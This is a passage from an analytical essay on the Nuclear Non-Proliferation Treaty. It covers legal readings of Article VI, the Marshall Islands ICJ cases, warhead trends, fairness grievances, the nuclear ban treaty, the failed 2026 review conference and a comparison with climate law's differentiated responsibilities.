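Ford answers that advisory opinions don't bind anyone and that nobody had asked the court about Article VI. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, also made the second point, although he voted for the court's conclusion.

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, supports a demanding reading on other grounds. In a 2011 book he argued that the NPT has three equal purposes (non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament) and that it is a contract in which each side made its promises in exchange for the other's. A critical review published by the Arms Control Association accepts one of his historical points, that the nuclear powers' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation and that the other two subjects were added when non-nuclear states joined the talks. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, called the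 book "the best legal case yet made" for such views but still rejected it. The Hudson Institute's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far* traces the idea of three "pillars" to American diplomats of the 1980s, who wanted delegations to talk less about disarmament and more about proliferation.

Joyner seems right that there was a bargain, but that doesn't settle what each side promised. The non-nuclear states may have given up a lot in return for only a promise to negotiate.

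Ford has the better argument on the wording. The court didn't explain how "pursue" comes to mean "conclude", and the drafting history is against that reading. By early 1968 Myrdal, who had pressed for more than most, accepted that states could hardly bind themselves in law "to arrive at agreements". Drafting records normally rank below the text in treaty interpretation, but here both support Ford. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that the five nuclear-weapon states did not commit themselves to complete disarmament.

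Burroughs (2026), who defends the court's view, concedes in *Remarks of John Burroughs* that a duty to negotiate generally requires meaningful talks but not an agreement, so Article VI would have to be an exception. He finds the exception reasonable because the treaty clearly names the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal. He also thinks the judges' wish to prevent a nuclear catastrophe influenced their view.

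Ford is less convincing on a second question, whether nuclear disarmament can wait for general disarmament. He relies on the preamble, in which the parties hope to eliminate nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately from that treaty. If the five could put off nuclear talks until every state was ready to disband its army, the separate mention would be redundant. The question still matters because at the 2026 review conference Russia argued for integrating nuclear disarmament "seamlessly" into general disarmament, which Burroughs thinks comes close to making the first depend on the second.

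The two readings are also closer in practice than they sound. No state can reach an agreement alone, so anyone applying the court's reading still has to judge each government by what it does to help or obstruct one. The readings differ mainly on whether negotiations can keep failing indefinitely. On Ford's reading, the five nuclear-weapon states could negotiate in good faith for a century, fail every time and never break the treaty, whereas on the court's reading some state would eventually be responsible for the failure.

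Ford's version also has a weakness, because it makes the duty nearly impossible to enforce. He writes that even a complete absence of negotiations would not by itself prove any particular state in breach, since its partners might be to blame. *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to his article, accepts many of his points if one reads Article VI as a contract clause, but maintains that it is mainly a political commitment and part of the treaty's central bargain.

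### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding answer from the International Court of Justice. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states (Fietta, *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*). It asked the court to declare that they had breached their disarmament obligations and, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), to order them to comply within a year. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so Article VI itself could bind only Britain.

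On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a duty to disarm. It held that it had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed the cases. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it (International Court of Justice, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, 2016).

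The International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain on a technical ground. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have failed to know, that the applicant opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations", but Britain had not attended, and the statement didn't mention British conduct. Abdulqawi Yusuf, the court's vice-president, objected in dissent that the majority had invented the awareness test.

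A clearer diplomatic letter beforehand might have fixed that defect, but the case faced other obstacles. Judge Peter Tomka believed there was a dispute and still voted against hearing the case because, in his view, the court could not assess Britain's part in negotiations without the other nuclear-armed states before it. His reasoning applies Ford's point about needing two willing governments to court procedure. In 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to take part.

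### How the treaty became permanent

The negotiators of the 1960s gave the NPT an initial term of 25 years. Harries shows that some of the strongest objections to a permanent treaty came from American allies. The Italian ambassador called permanence an "iron corset", and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, spoke of his responsibility to younger Germans. Article X.2 required the parties to meet when the term ended and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

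A fixed term gave the non-nuclear-weapon states leverage. If the five nuclear-weapon states had done too little to disarm, the others could have renewed the treaty for, say, another ten years and made the next renewal depend on progress. In May 1995 the parties instead extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Timerbaev stresses that they did so only after the nuclear-weapon states had reaffirmed their commitment to eliminate their arsenals. The five received a permanent benefit in exchange for promises to be kept later, and the other states could no longer use renewal to hold them to those promises.

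This leverage was never as strong as it looks. States that let the treaty lapse would have hurt themselves, because their neighbours would have been free to build bombs. Harries calls the fixed term a "political pressure valve", but also regards its removal as an undoubted gain for security. A series of short renewals would have been much less dangerous than a lapse, but after 1995 states no longer had that option either.

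### Promises made in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The 1995 conference adopted a programme of action on Article VI when it extended the treaty. Its three parts were a nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996, immediate negotiations on a ban on making bomb material, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear weapons. The 2000 review conference agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 the parties repeated that undertaking in a 64-point action plan, with 22 of the points on disarmament.

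| Promise | Year | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclude a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions | 1995 | States adopted it in 1996. It is not in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, among them the United States, China and Russia. |
| Negotiate a ban on making material for bombs | 1995, 2000, 2010 | No treaty exists. |
| Bring the START II treaty into force and conclude START III | 2000 | START II never entered into force, and negotiations on START III never began. |
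| Preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001. |
| Reduce arsenals further | 2000, 2010 | The United States and Russia agreed on cuts in 2002 and 2010. The 2010 treaty has now expired. |
| Be more open about arsenals | 2000, 2010 | Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. |
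| Eliminate all nuclear weapons | 2000, 2010 | The five have never opened negotiations on it. |

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The bans on testing and on bomb material also depend on states outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, so the five nuclear-weapon states are not to blame for every gap, but only they could have carried out the promises about their own arsenals.

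Whether these promises are legally binding is also disputed. A later agreement among the parties can guide a treaty's interpretation, and the 2000 text expressly links the elimination of arsenals to Article VI, which supports the court's reading. Ford replies that the conference called its document a report and listed good policies without intending to create law. He may be right about the thirteen steps as a list, but the undertaking itself is harder to dismiss, because the five nuclear-weapon states accepted it as an account of what they had already committed to.

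### The count of warheads

The American arsenal peaked at 32,500 weapons in 1967, the year before the NPT opened for signature. The Soviet arsenal kept growing, and by Ford's figures it reached 36,300 in 1980, when the United States had 24,300. Estimates of the combined peak in the 1980s range from 60,000 to 80,000, with about 70,000 a common figure. The arms race that was to end "at an early date" therefore continued for nearly twenty years under the treaty.

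By January 2026, the number of nuclear warheads had fallen roughly 80 to 85 per cent from its peak. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states had 12,187 warheads that month. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

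The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts usable stockpiles about 130 warheads above SIPRI's estimate for the previous January. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos in its north. Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal in 2021 and plans to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. The United States and Russia, which have 83 per cent of the usable warheads, kept their stockpiles roughly stable in 2025, but both have large modernisation programmes and are likely to deploy more.

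New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, has also expired. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads under its counting rules. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in February 2026 with no successor.

Defenders of the nuclear-weapon states reply that the cuts since the peak are at least partial compliance. Ford wrote in 2007 that the United States had dismantled more than 13,000 weapons since 1988, given up whole classes of missile under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, and agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons uranium from Russia to make reactor fuel. That fuel then supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Some critics say that the two powers were only adjusting to the end of the Cold War. Ford answers that disarmament was meant to happen this way,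 since the NPT's preamble treats easing tension as the way to make it possible.

This is a good reply for the period from 1987 to about 2010. Article VI covers "effective measures", and destroying thousands of warheads surely counts as one, whatever the motive. *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* even argues that the article was aimed mainly at the arms race, which by its account had ended by 1991.

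But the duty didn't end in 1991 or 2010, and past cuts can't excuse a state from negotiating now. If reductions are evidence of good faith, increases must be evidence against it. Ford applied that standard to China in 2007, writing that its build-up raised "serious (if under-remarked) Article VI problems". The British and French increases raise such problems by the same standard. The present record of the five nuclear-weapon states therefore looks poor even on the least demanding reading of Article VI.

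Identifying the state at fault is harder. The United States wants China to join talks on limiting arms, while China says that the two largest nuclear powers must first make deep cuts. Each can claim to be willing and blame the other, and a duty of conduct offers no good way to determine which is at fault.

### Common and differentiated responsibilities

The same argument goes on in the language of responsibility. The preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference ran from 28 April to 9 May 2025. In *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, a study for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, Megan Dee (2025) collected every use of "responsible", "irresponsible" and related words in the meeting's speeches and papers, and found 330.

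Delegations assigned some responsibilities to all parties, such as preventing the use of nuclear weapons and achieving a world without them. They assigned the five nuclear-weapon states a "special" or "primary" responsibility to disarm, to meet their obligations under Article VI and to report on their arsenals. They assigned the United States and Russia a further responsibility to make substantial cuts because they had the largest arsenals. Some delegations also held the nuclear-weapon states responsible for repairing the harm from their past tests.

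Dee describes the pattern as common but differentiated responsibilities. The phrase comes from climate law, where it means that all states have a duty to act, but not an equal one. On this view, the most capable states owe more because of what they have and what they have done, so their position is much closer to a burden than a privilege.

The study shows much more about how governments argue than about what they accept. Dee notes that the list includes responsibilities that others assign to the five nuclear-weapon states and that the five may reject. When non-nuclear states speak of special responsibility, they usually mean a duty to disarm. The nuclear-weapon states also used the language of responsibility for their own purposes. France called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state", which makes good behaviour a reason for keeping the weapons, and Britain called Russia an irresponsible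 one.

### Is the privilege temporary?

The negotiators intended the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states to be temporary. Harries found that delegates from both groups called the treaty "not an end in itself". The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* describes a shared expectation that disarmament would advance as security conditions allowed.

The treaty's text makes very little of this legally binding. A temporary privilege needs an end date, an event that ends it, or someone other than the holder who can decide it is over. The Chemical Weapons Convention has deadlines, and inspectors confirm when a state has destroyed its last weapon. Under Article VI, the five nuclear-weapon states decide for themselves whether conditions are right for disarmament, and their own arsenals are among the conditions that make it difficult.

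The text of Article VI binds every party equally. In practice, the burden is heavier for the five nuclear-weapon states, because they have weapons to give up and a state like Ireland has none. The 2000 undertaking does name the nuclear-weapon states, and it comes closest to the kind of duty that climate law places on rich countries. But it has no schedule, and its legal force is in doubt.

Article VI still has some effect. It gives the other parties a standard for criticising the five nuclear-weapon states, and it makes it hard for any of the five to claim that the treaty entitles it to keep nuclear weapons for ever. Governments have also found it useful to show that they are complying. For example, the 1994 US nuclear policy review presented cuts under the START treaties as proof of the country's commitment to Article VI.

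So the NPT still grants the nuclear-weapon states a privilege, and the parties have attached to it a real but weak duty to negotiate its end. Since 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states have had no renewal vote to use as leverage for strengthening that duty. They can still refuse to agree on a final document at a review conference, or join the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its parties. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document.

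## What has unequal treatment cost the nuclear treaty?

Governments complained about the NPT's unequal terms before it opened for signature, but nearly all joined anyway. Every sign of lost legitimacy has since appeared, including refusals to join and a rival treaty, but many of these signs have other causes.

### The apartheid charge

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in the journal *Foreign Affairs* under the title "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they make five other countries safer. As long as those five use the bomb as a currency of power, he wrote, "why should India voluntarily devalue its own state power and national security?" Singh would accept either global disarmament or equal security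 for all. He thought the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 had made disarmament much less likely.

The word "apartheid" overstates the case. Black South Africans never consented to apartheid, whereas the non-nuclear-weapon states signed the NPT, and India, which didn't sign, had no duties under it. One answer to Singh's argument is that a world with five nuclear-armed states may be safer than a world with thirty, even if each of the thirty would feel safer with a bomb. But that only justifies keeping the number small. It doesn't justify including France and excluding India, a distinction the treaty bases only on a cutoff date.

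Singh was also defending his own government's recent action, which makes his complaint less credible. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporters that had shut it out of nuclear trade until the 2008 waiver. The application suggests that India objected at least partly to its own place in the hierarchy.

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that states will accept unequal rules if a principle justifies them. In the NPT that principle is the exchange of non-proliferation for disarmament, so the inequality is legitimate only as long as it is temporary. It may last a long time, but there has to be some prospect of it ending. Britain and France have instead signed a fifty-year pact on maintaining their nuclear stockpiles. Many non-nuclear states now see a treaty that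 was meant to transform the world as a way to manage it for the benefit of the five recognized nuclear powers.

Tannenwald adds some specific grievances. The treaty's five nuclear powers have nuclear weapons to deter attack and their allies rely on American protection, while everyone else has to trust in law. The IAEA checks that non-nuclear states aren't building bombs, but no institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one. Governments that aren't seeking nuclear weapons regularly make these complaints, so she doesn't think they are just excuses.

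Kjølv Egeland, a Norwegian researcher, is less hopeful about the exchange itself. His Oxford thesis, *The Road to Prohibition* (2017), treats disarmament diplomacy since 1968 as a struggle over a hierarchy that the NPT wrote into law. In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021), he argues that describing this hierarchy as an orderly bargain leading to disarmament helps make it acceptable. Tannenwald thinks the five could restore the treaty's legitimacy by keeping their promise to disarm, whereas Egeland thinks the promise has helped them even though they haven't kept it. If he is right, most of the loss of legitimacy will come late, once enough governments stop believing the promise.

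### States that stayed out or left

Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. Only India objected centrally to the treaty's inequality, saying it would sign if the five recognised nuclear states accepted a firm timetable for disarmament. But India had also lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan wanted a bomb because India had one. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, was worried about hostile neighbours.

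North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspicious sites, it announced that it would leave, but it suspended the decision a day before the withdrawal took effect. It left in 2003, after the United States accused it of enriching uranium in secret, and tested a bomb in 2006. The government blamed American hostility for its withdrawal and said the IAEA was biased. However, a state with a hidden weapons programme has a reason to leave any treaty that sends inspectors, even one that treats all states equally. North Korea's departure is therefore poor evidence that unfairness drives states out.

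Iran is a harder case. It was still a party to the treaty in late August 2026, more than a year after Israel and the United States first bombed its enrichment sites. In November 2025 the IAEA's governing board urged Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Within weeks Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, had introduced a bill to leave the treaty (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*).

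In August, Iranian lawmakers again raised the idea of leaving the treaty. Analysts cited in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought the threat might give Iran more leverage than leaving would. The IAEA says it can no longer keep track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says the war made inspections impossible. The dispute is back before the UN Security Council.

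If Iran does leave, the bombing will be a bigger reason than Article VI. But the bombing is also an example of unequal treatment. A nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty attacked sites under IAEA safeguards in a member state that the treaty forbids to have nuclear weapons. Tannenwald quotes an earlier remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, the former head of the IAEA, that a state with nuclear weapons is "buying insurance against attack". Other governments may draw the same conclusion from Iran's experience, whatever they think of the 1968 bargain.

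### A ban that treats every party alike

The clearest sign that unequal treatment has weakened the nuclear treaty's legitimacy is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017 and which entered into force in 2021. It forbids all its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no separate category for states that already have them. A nuclear-armed state may join but must destroy its weapons.

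Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, traces the ban to meetings on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons that began in 2013, and to the failure of the NPT review conference in 2015. Many non-nuclear states concluded that the five nuclear-weapon states would never disarm through the NPT and that another forum was needed. This loss of belief is roughly what one would expect from Egeland's argument.

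The ban now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), so just over half of the world's states have at least signed it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). Allies that depend on American nuclear protection, such as Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, have not joined either. Germany attended the first meeting of the ban's parties in 2022 as an observer, but its delegate said that joining would "collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence" (Arms Control Association, *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*).

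The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. The parties adopted a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also took nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but didn't settle its long-term funding. Consensus is much easier at these meetings than at NPT conferences because the states with nuclear weapons don't take part.

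The complaint behind the ban is more credible than India's in 1998 because Ireland, Austria and New Zealand don't want nuclear weapons and gain no military advantage from saying the NPT is unfair. But the damage to the NPT is hard to find. No government has left it to join the ban, and Hanson says the ban's supporters saw the two treaties as complementary. The five's main loss is the ability to present the NPT as the only respectable route to disarmament.

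The ban's equal terms have so far attracted no state that has nuclear weapons, whereas the NPT's unequal terms brought in all five nuclear-weapon states.

### Why review conferences fail

Only four of the NPT's eleven review conferences (in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) ended with an agreed final document. The seven failures had different causes.

| Year | Main dispute | Connection to unequal treatment |
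|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Slow progress on disarmament and a test ban | Direct |
| 1990 | A test ban, on which Mexico insisted | Direct |
| 1995 | The five's record on disarmament, although the parties still extended the treaty | Direct |
| 2005 | American refusal to reaffirm the disarmament steps agreed in 2000, along with disputes over Iran and the Middle East | Largely direct |
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Partial |
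| 2022 | The Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation | Very little |
| 2026 | A paragraph on Iran | Partial |

The early failures of the treaty's review conferences were mostly over the bargain between the five nuclear-weapon states and the other members, and the recent ones mostly over regional conflicts. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text because it mentioned the occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which equal terms would not have prevented.

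The dispute of 2015 goes back to the treaty's permanent extension. Arab states accepted the extension without a vote only after the parties adopted a resolution, aimed at Israel, calling for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. The 2010 conference promised a regional meeting on the subject by 2012, but it never took place, and Egypt walked out of a preparatory session in 2013. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a new proposal for the meeting. The regional quarrel was also a complaint about fairness, because Egypt had forgone the bomb and helped make the treaty permanent, while Israel stayed outside it with American protection. Tannenwald quotes the Egyptian ambassador Hisham Badr as saying that his region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

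Neither the fairness of the terms nor the state of the arms race predicts these results well. The 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were near their peak, and the 1990 conference failed while arsenals were shrinking. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) credits the 1985 success to the United States and the Soviet Union, which put their differences aside to protect the treaty.

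### The conference of 2026

The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the second attack on Iran. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial job (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented a draft early to leave time for bargaining, then cut it from thirteen pages to eight by dropping points that governments couldn't agree on.

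The United States insisted that the document fault Iran for breaching its safeguards obligations. Early drafts discussed those breaches and the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites at length. In the last draft, Viet replaced these passages with a single paragraph that called for compliance with safeguards and emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, reports that it was the only paragraph still in brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed. Iran rejected the reference and objected to the removal of the criticism of the attacks.

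On one view, Iran was being asked to repeat a promise it had already made, since Article II forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. But the paragraph didn't mention Japan or Brazil, to which Article II applies equally. The word "never" also goes further than the treaty, which allows any party to withdraw.

On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the text to the conference. Doing so would have forced the objectors to block it in public.

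By then the nuclear-weapon states had removed most of what the others wanted on disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that the five states methodically forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin negotiations, or even to hold discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". That is weaker than Article VI, which even on Ford's reading contains a duty to pursue negotiations.

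The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other losses. Criticism of growing and modernised arsenals disappeared, as did a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. A paragraph on nuclear sharing among allies shrank to a neutral mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements before Viet deleted it. Sethi and Samudra (2026) find this unsurprising, because France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference. The non-nuclear states did keep the language supporting the test ban treaty, over strong American opposition.

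The five cooperated on these deletions but quarrelled about almost everything else. The United States accused China of having conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. China said it had no interest in the multilateral talks that the United States proposed, which it called an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. Russia objected to a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, and Viet dropped it, to the dismay of Japan and South Korea.

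One modest reform might have survived on its own. The draft would have had the nuclear-weapon states present reports on their performance at a special session, where other parties could discuss them. Elbahtimy explains that earlier versions required this in every review cycle, with an interactive discussion. The last version required it only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant without civil society or international organisations present.

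According to the United Nations, the United States proposed at the closing session that the section on the review process, including this reform, be adopted as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and China argued that the conference could not pick out one part of a package. Chatham House says instead that Viet asked for the decision and that Iran joined Russia and China in blocking it. In both accounts, two of the five nuclear-weapon states helped stop a measure that would have made all five a little more accountable.

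Chatham House names the Iran conflict as the primary cause of the failure, though it thinks something else might have wrecked the conference anyway. Wilfred Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming the Iran wording hid the draft's shortcomings. Both explanations can be true. The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the last draft, and the New Agenda Coalition, the six states that press for disarmament, said that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility. Without the dispute over Iran, the conference might well have adopted a document that committed the five to less than the 2010 document did, and most observers would have called it a success.

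Regional conflict was the main factor in whether conferences agreed on a document, while the power of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states largely determined what it could say about disarmament. A count of failed conferences would not show the five states' influence, but Elbahtimy noticed it in the mood of the treaty's traditional supporters, many of whom no longer cared whether the text passed. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes a related change, in which governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate rather than as parts of one exchange.

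### New duties that states refuse

After the conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep meeting their non-proliferation obligations if the five neglected disarmament. Her warning covers both the possibility that resentful states will build bombs and the possibility that they will stay within the rules but refuse to help strengthen them.

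The evidence for the refusals is much better. Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, so Brazil has never accepted the wider inspections of the IAEA's additional protocol. In 2013 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that the parties should avoid anything that would "further increase the imbalance" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Tannenwald concludes that non-nuclear states often withhold this kind of cooperation because they find new measures unfair, not because they doubt the measures would work.

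Attempts to restrict uranium enrichment have met similar resistance. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and American officials hoped that others would follow. South Korea, a close American ally, objected that Japan was allowed to do both. When the IAEA approved a bank of reactor fuel for states that don't enrich their own, Iran's ambassador called it "nuclear apartheid".

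The 2008 exception for India also hindered arms control. Pakistan cited this "discriminatory waiver" as its reason for blocking talks on a treaty to ban the production of bomb material. Those talks would take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where one member's objection is enough to stop them.

All these governments also had practical reasons to object. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its submarine reactor, South Korea wants to export nuclear technology, and Pakistan has long feared that a production ban would make India's advantage permanent. Tannenwald admits that security and money play a part, and her evidence comes largely from what diplomats say. About three quarters of the non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted an additional protocol by 2025, so resentment has not stopped most of them from agreeing to stricter inspections. Resentment matters most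 in a small group of technically advanced states, where inspectors have the most to check.

In April 2009 President Barack Obama said in Prague that the United States had a moral responsibility to act on disarmament, and a year later he signed New START. If unfairness explains the refusals, cooperation should have improved afterwards, though this is a rough test. The preparatory meeting that followed his speech went much better than earlier ones, and the 2010 conference reached consensus. But the non-aligned states still refused to make the additional protocol compulsory. Better behaviour by the five nuclear-weapon states seems to have produced goodwill and an agreed text, but not a burdensome new duty.

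### Does resentment spread the bomb?

Jeffrey Knopf's article *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012) examines whether cuts by the nuclear powers make other states more willing to help stop proliferation. Supporters of disarmament often claim that they do. Sceptics reply that governments decide whether to seek nuclear weapons on security grounds, regardless of how many warheads the United States has.

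Knopf found both sides too simple. He compared several ways disarmament might matter with the available evidence. For example, keeping a promise may encourage others to keep theirs, and cuts may weaken the idea that great powers need nuclear weapons. But cuts may also alarm allies who rely on American protection, and those allies might then want their own bombs. He concluded that progress on disarmament probably helps, but that the effect is modest and varies by state. He analyzed mechanisms and cases rather than running a statistical test, so he gives no figure for the size of the effect.

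*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, does use statistics, but to answer a different question: whether joining the NPT makes a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading, because states with no interest in a bomb find it easiest to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore estimated each government's general willingness to join treaties from its record on many other agreements, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

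This is good evidence that the treaty restrains states despite its unfairness. It isn't conclusive, because a government may readily sign treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu didn't test whether a fairer treaty would have restrained states more. Their result is also an average over several decades, so it can't show whether the restraint is now weakening.

### Collusion between the superpowers

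Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation for the treaty's survival in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their formal model, the NPT works much like a cartel. The United States and the Soviet Union each lost influence when other states acquired the bomb, and neither could easily stop the spread alone. By colluding, they could pressure both friends and rivals. West Germany, for example, had to consider how Washington, as well as Moscow, would respond if it built a bomb.

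On this account, most states stay in the treaty because they would be in danger if their neighbours acquired nuclear weapons and would lose a lot by defying both superpowers. The disarmament promise made the treaty's terms more polite, but the treaty doesn't depend on it. The model therefore predicts that the treaty will stay stable even if it is unfair, as long as the strongest states keep enforcing it together.

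The membership figures fit this prediction well. The NPT has about 190 parties, and only four nuclear-armed states are outside it. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of thirty or forty nuclear-armed states. If unfairness were enough to destroy a treaty, this one should have lost many more members since 1995. The consensus of 1985 also fits the theory, as does the way the five united in 2026 to protect their own freedom of action.

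Collusion doesn't explain why Ireland spent years negotiating a ban that the nuclear powers opposed, or why Brazil insisted on linking inspections to disarmament. Tannenwald's account explains both better. The two explanations are compatible if security and pressure keep states in the treaty while resentment limits what they will add to it.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is also less reassuring now than it was in 2015. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and in 2026 the mention of North Korea was cut from the draft because Russia objected. If the NPT depends on the strongest states working together against new nuclear powers, a breakdown in cooperation between the United States and Russia could hurt it far more than decades of complaints from non-aligned states.

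The membership figures are stronger evidence that the treaty is stable than that it is legitimate. Almost no party has left, which shows that governments prefer this treaty to none. They might still prefer a fairer one, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment that would make it fairer.

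## What more does climate law ask of capable states?

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, opened for signature in 1992, has 198 parties. Like the NPT, it divides them into groups, but it gives the most capable group extra duties. Its governing principle is common but differentiated responsibilities, which means that all parties have duties, but not equal ones. Article 3(1) adds that developed countries "should take the lead" (United Nations, 1992). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 made these duties more specific.

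### Two lists of states

The convention names the states with extra duties in two annexes. The United Nations (1992) edition, which includes later changes, lists 42 states in Annex I, plus what is now the European Union. Fourteen of the 42 are formerly communist countries that were moving to a market economy. Annex II leaves out these fourteen and lists 23 of the other states, plus the European Union. Russia must therefore limit its emissions, but the convention doesn't oblige it to pay for other states' efforts.

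Every party has some duties under Article 4(1), such as publishing an inventory of its emissions and a programme for limiting them. Article 4(2) adds that each Annex I state must adopt policies that limit its emissions and report on the results. The target is vague. One subparagraph recognises that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the 1990s would help. The next requires states to report "with the aim of returning" to their 1990 levels, but gives no date. No sentence obliges a state to reach its 1990 level by 2000. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994), which approved the convention, nonetheless combines the two subparagraphs and describes the aim as a return to 1990 levels by the end of the decade.

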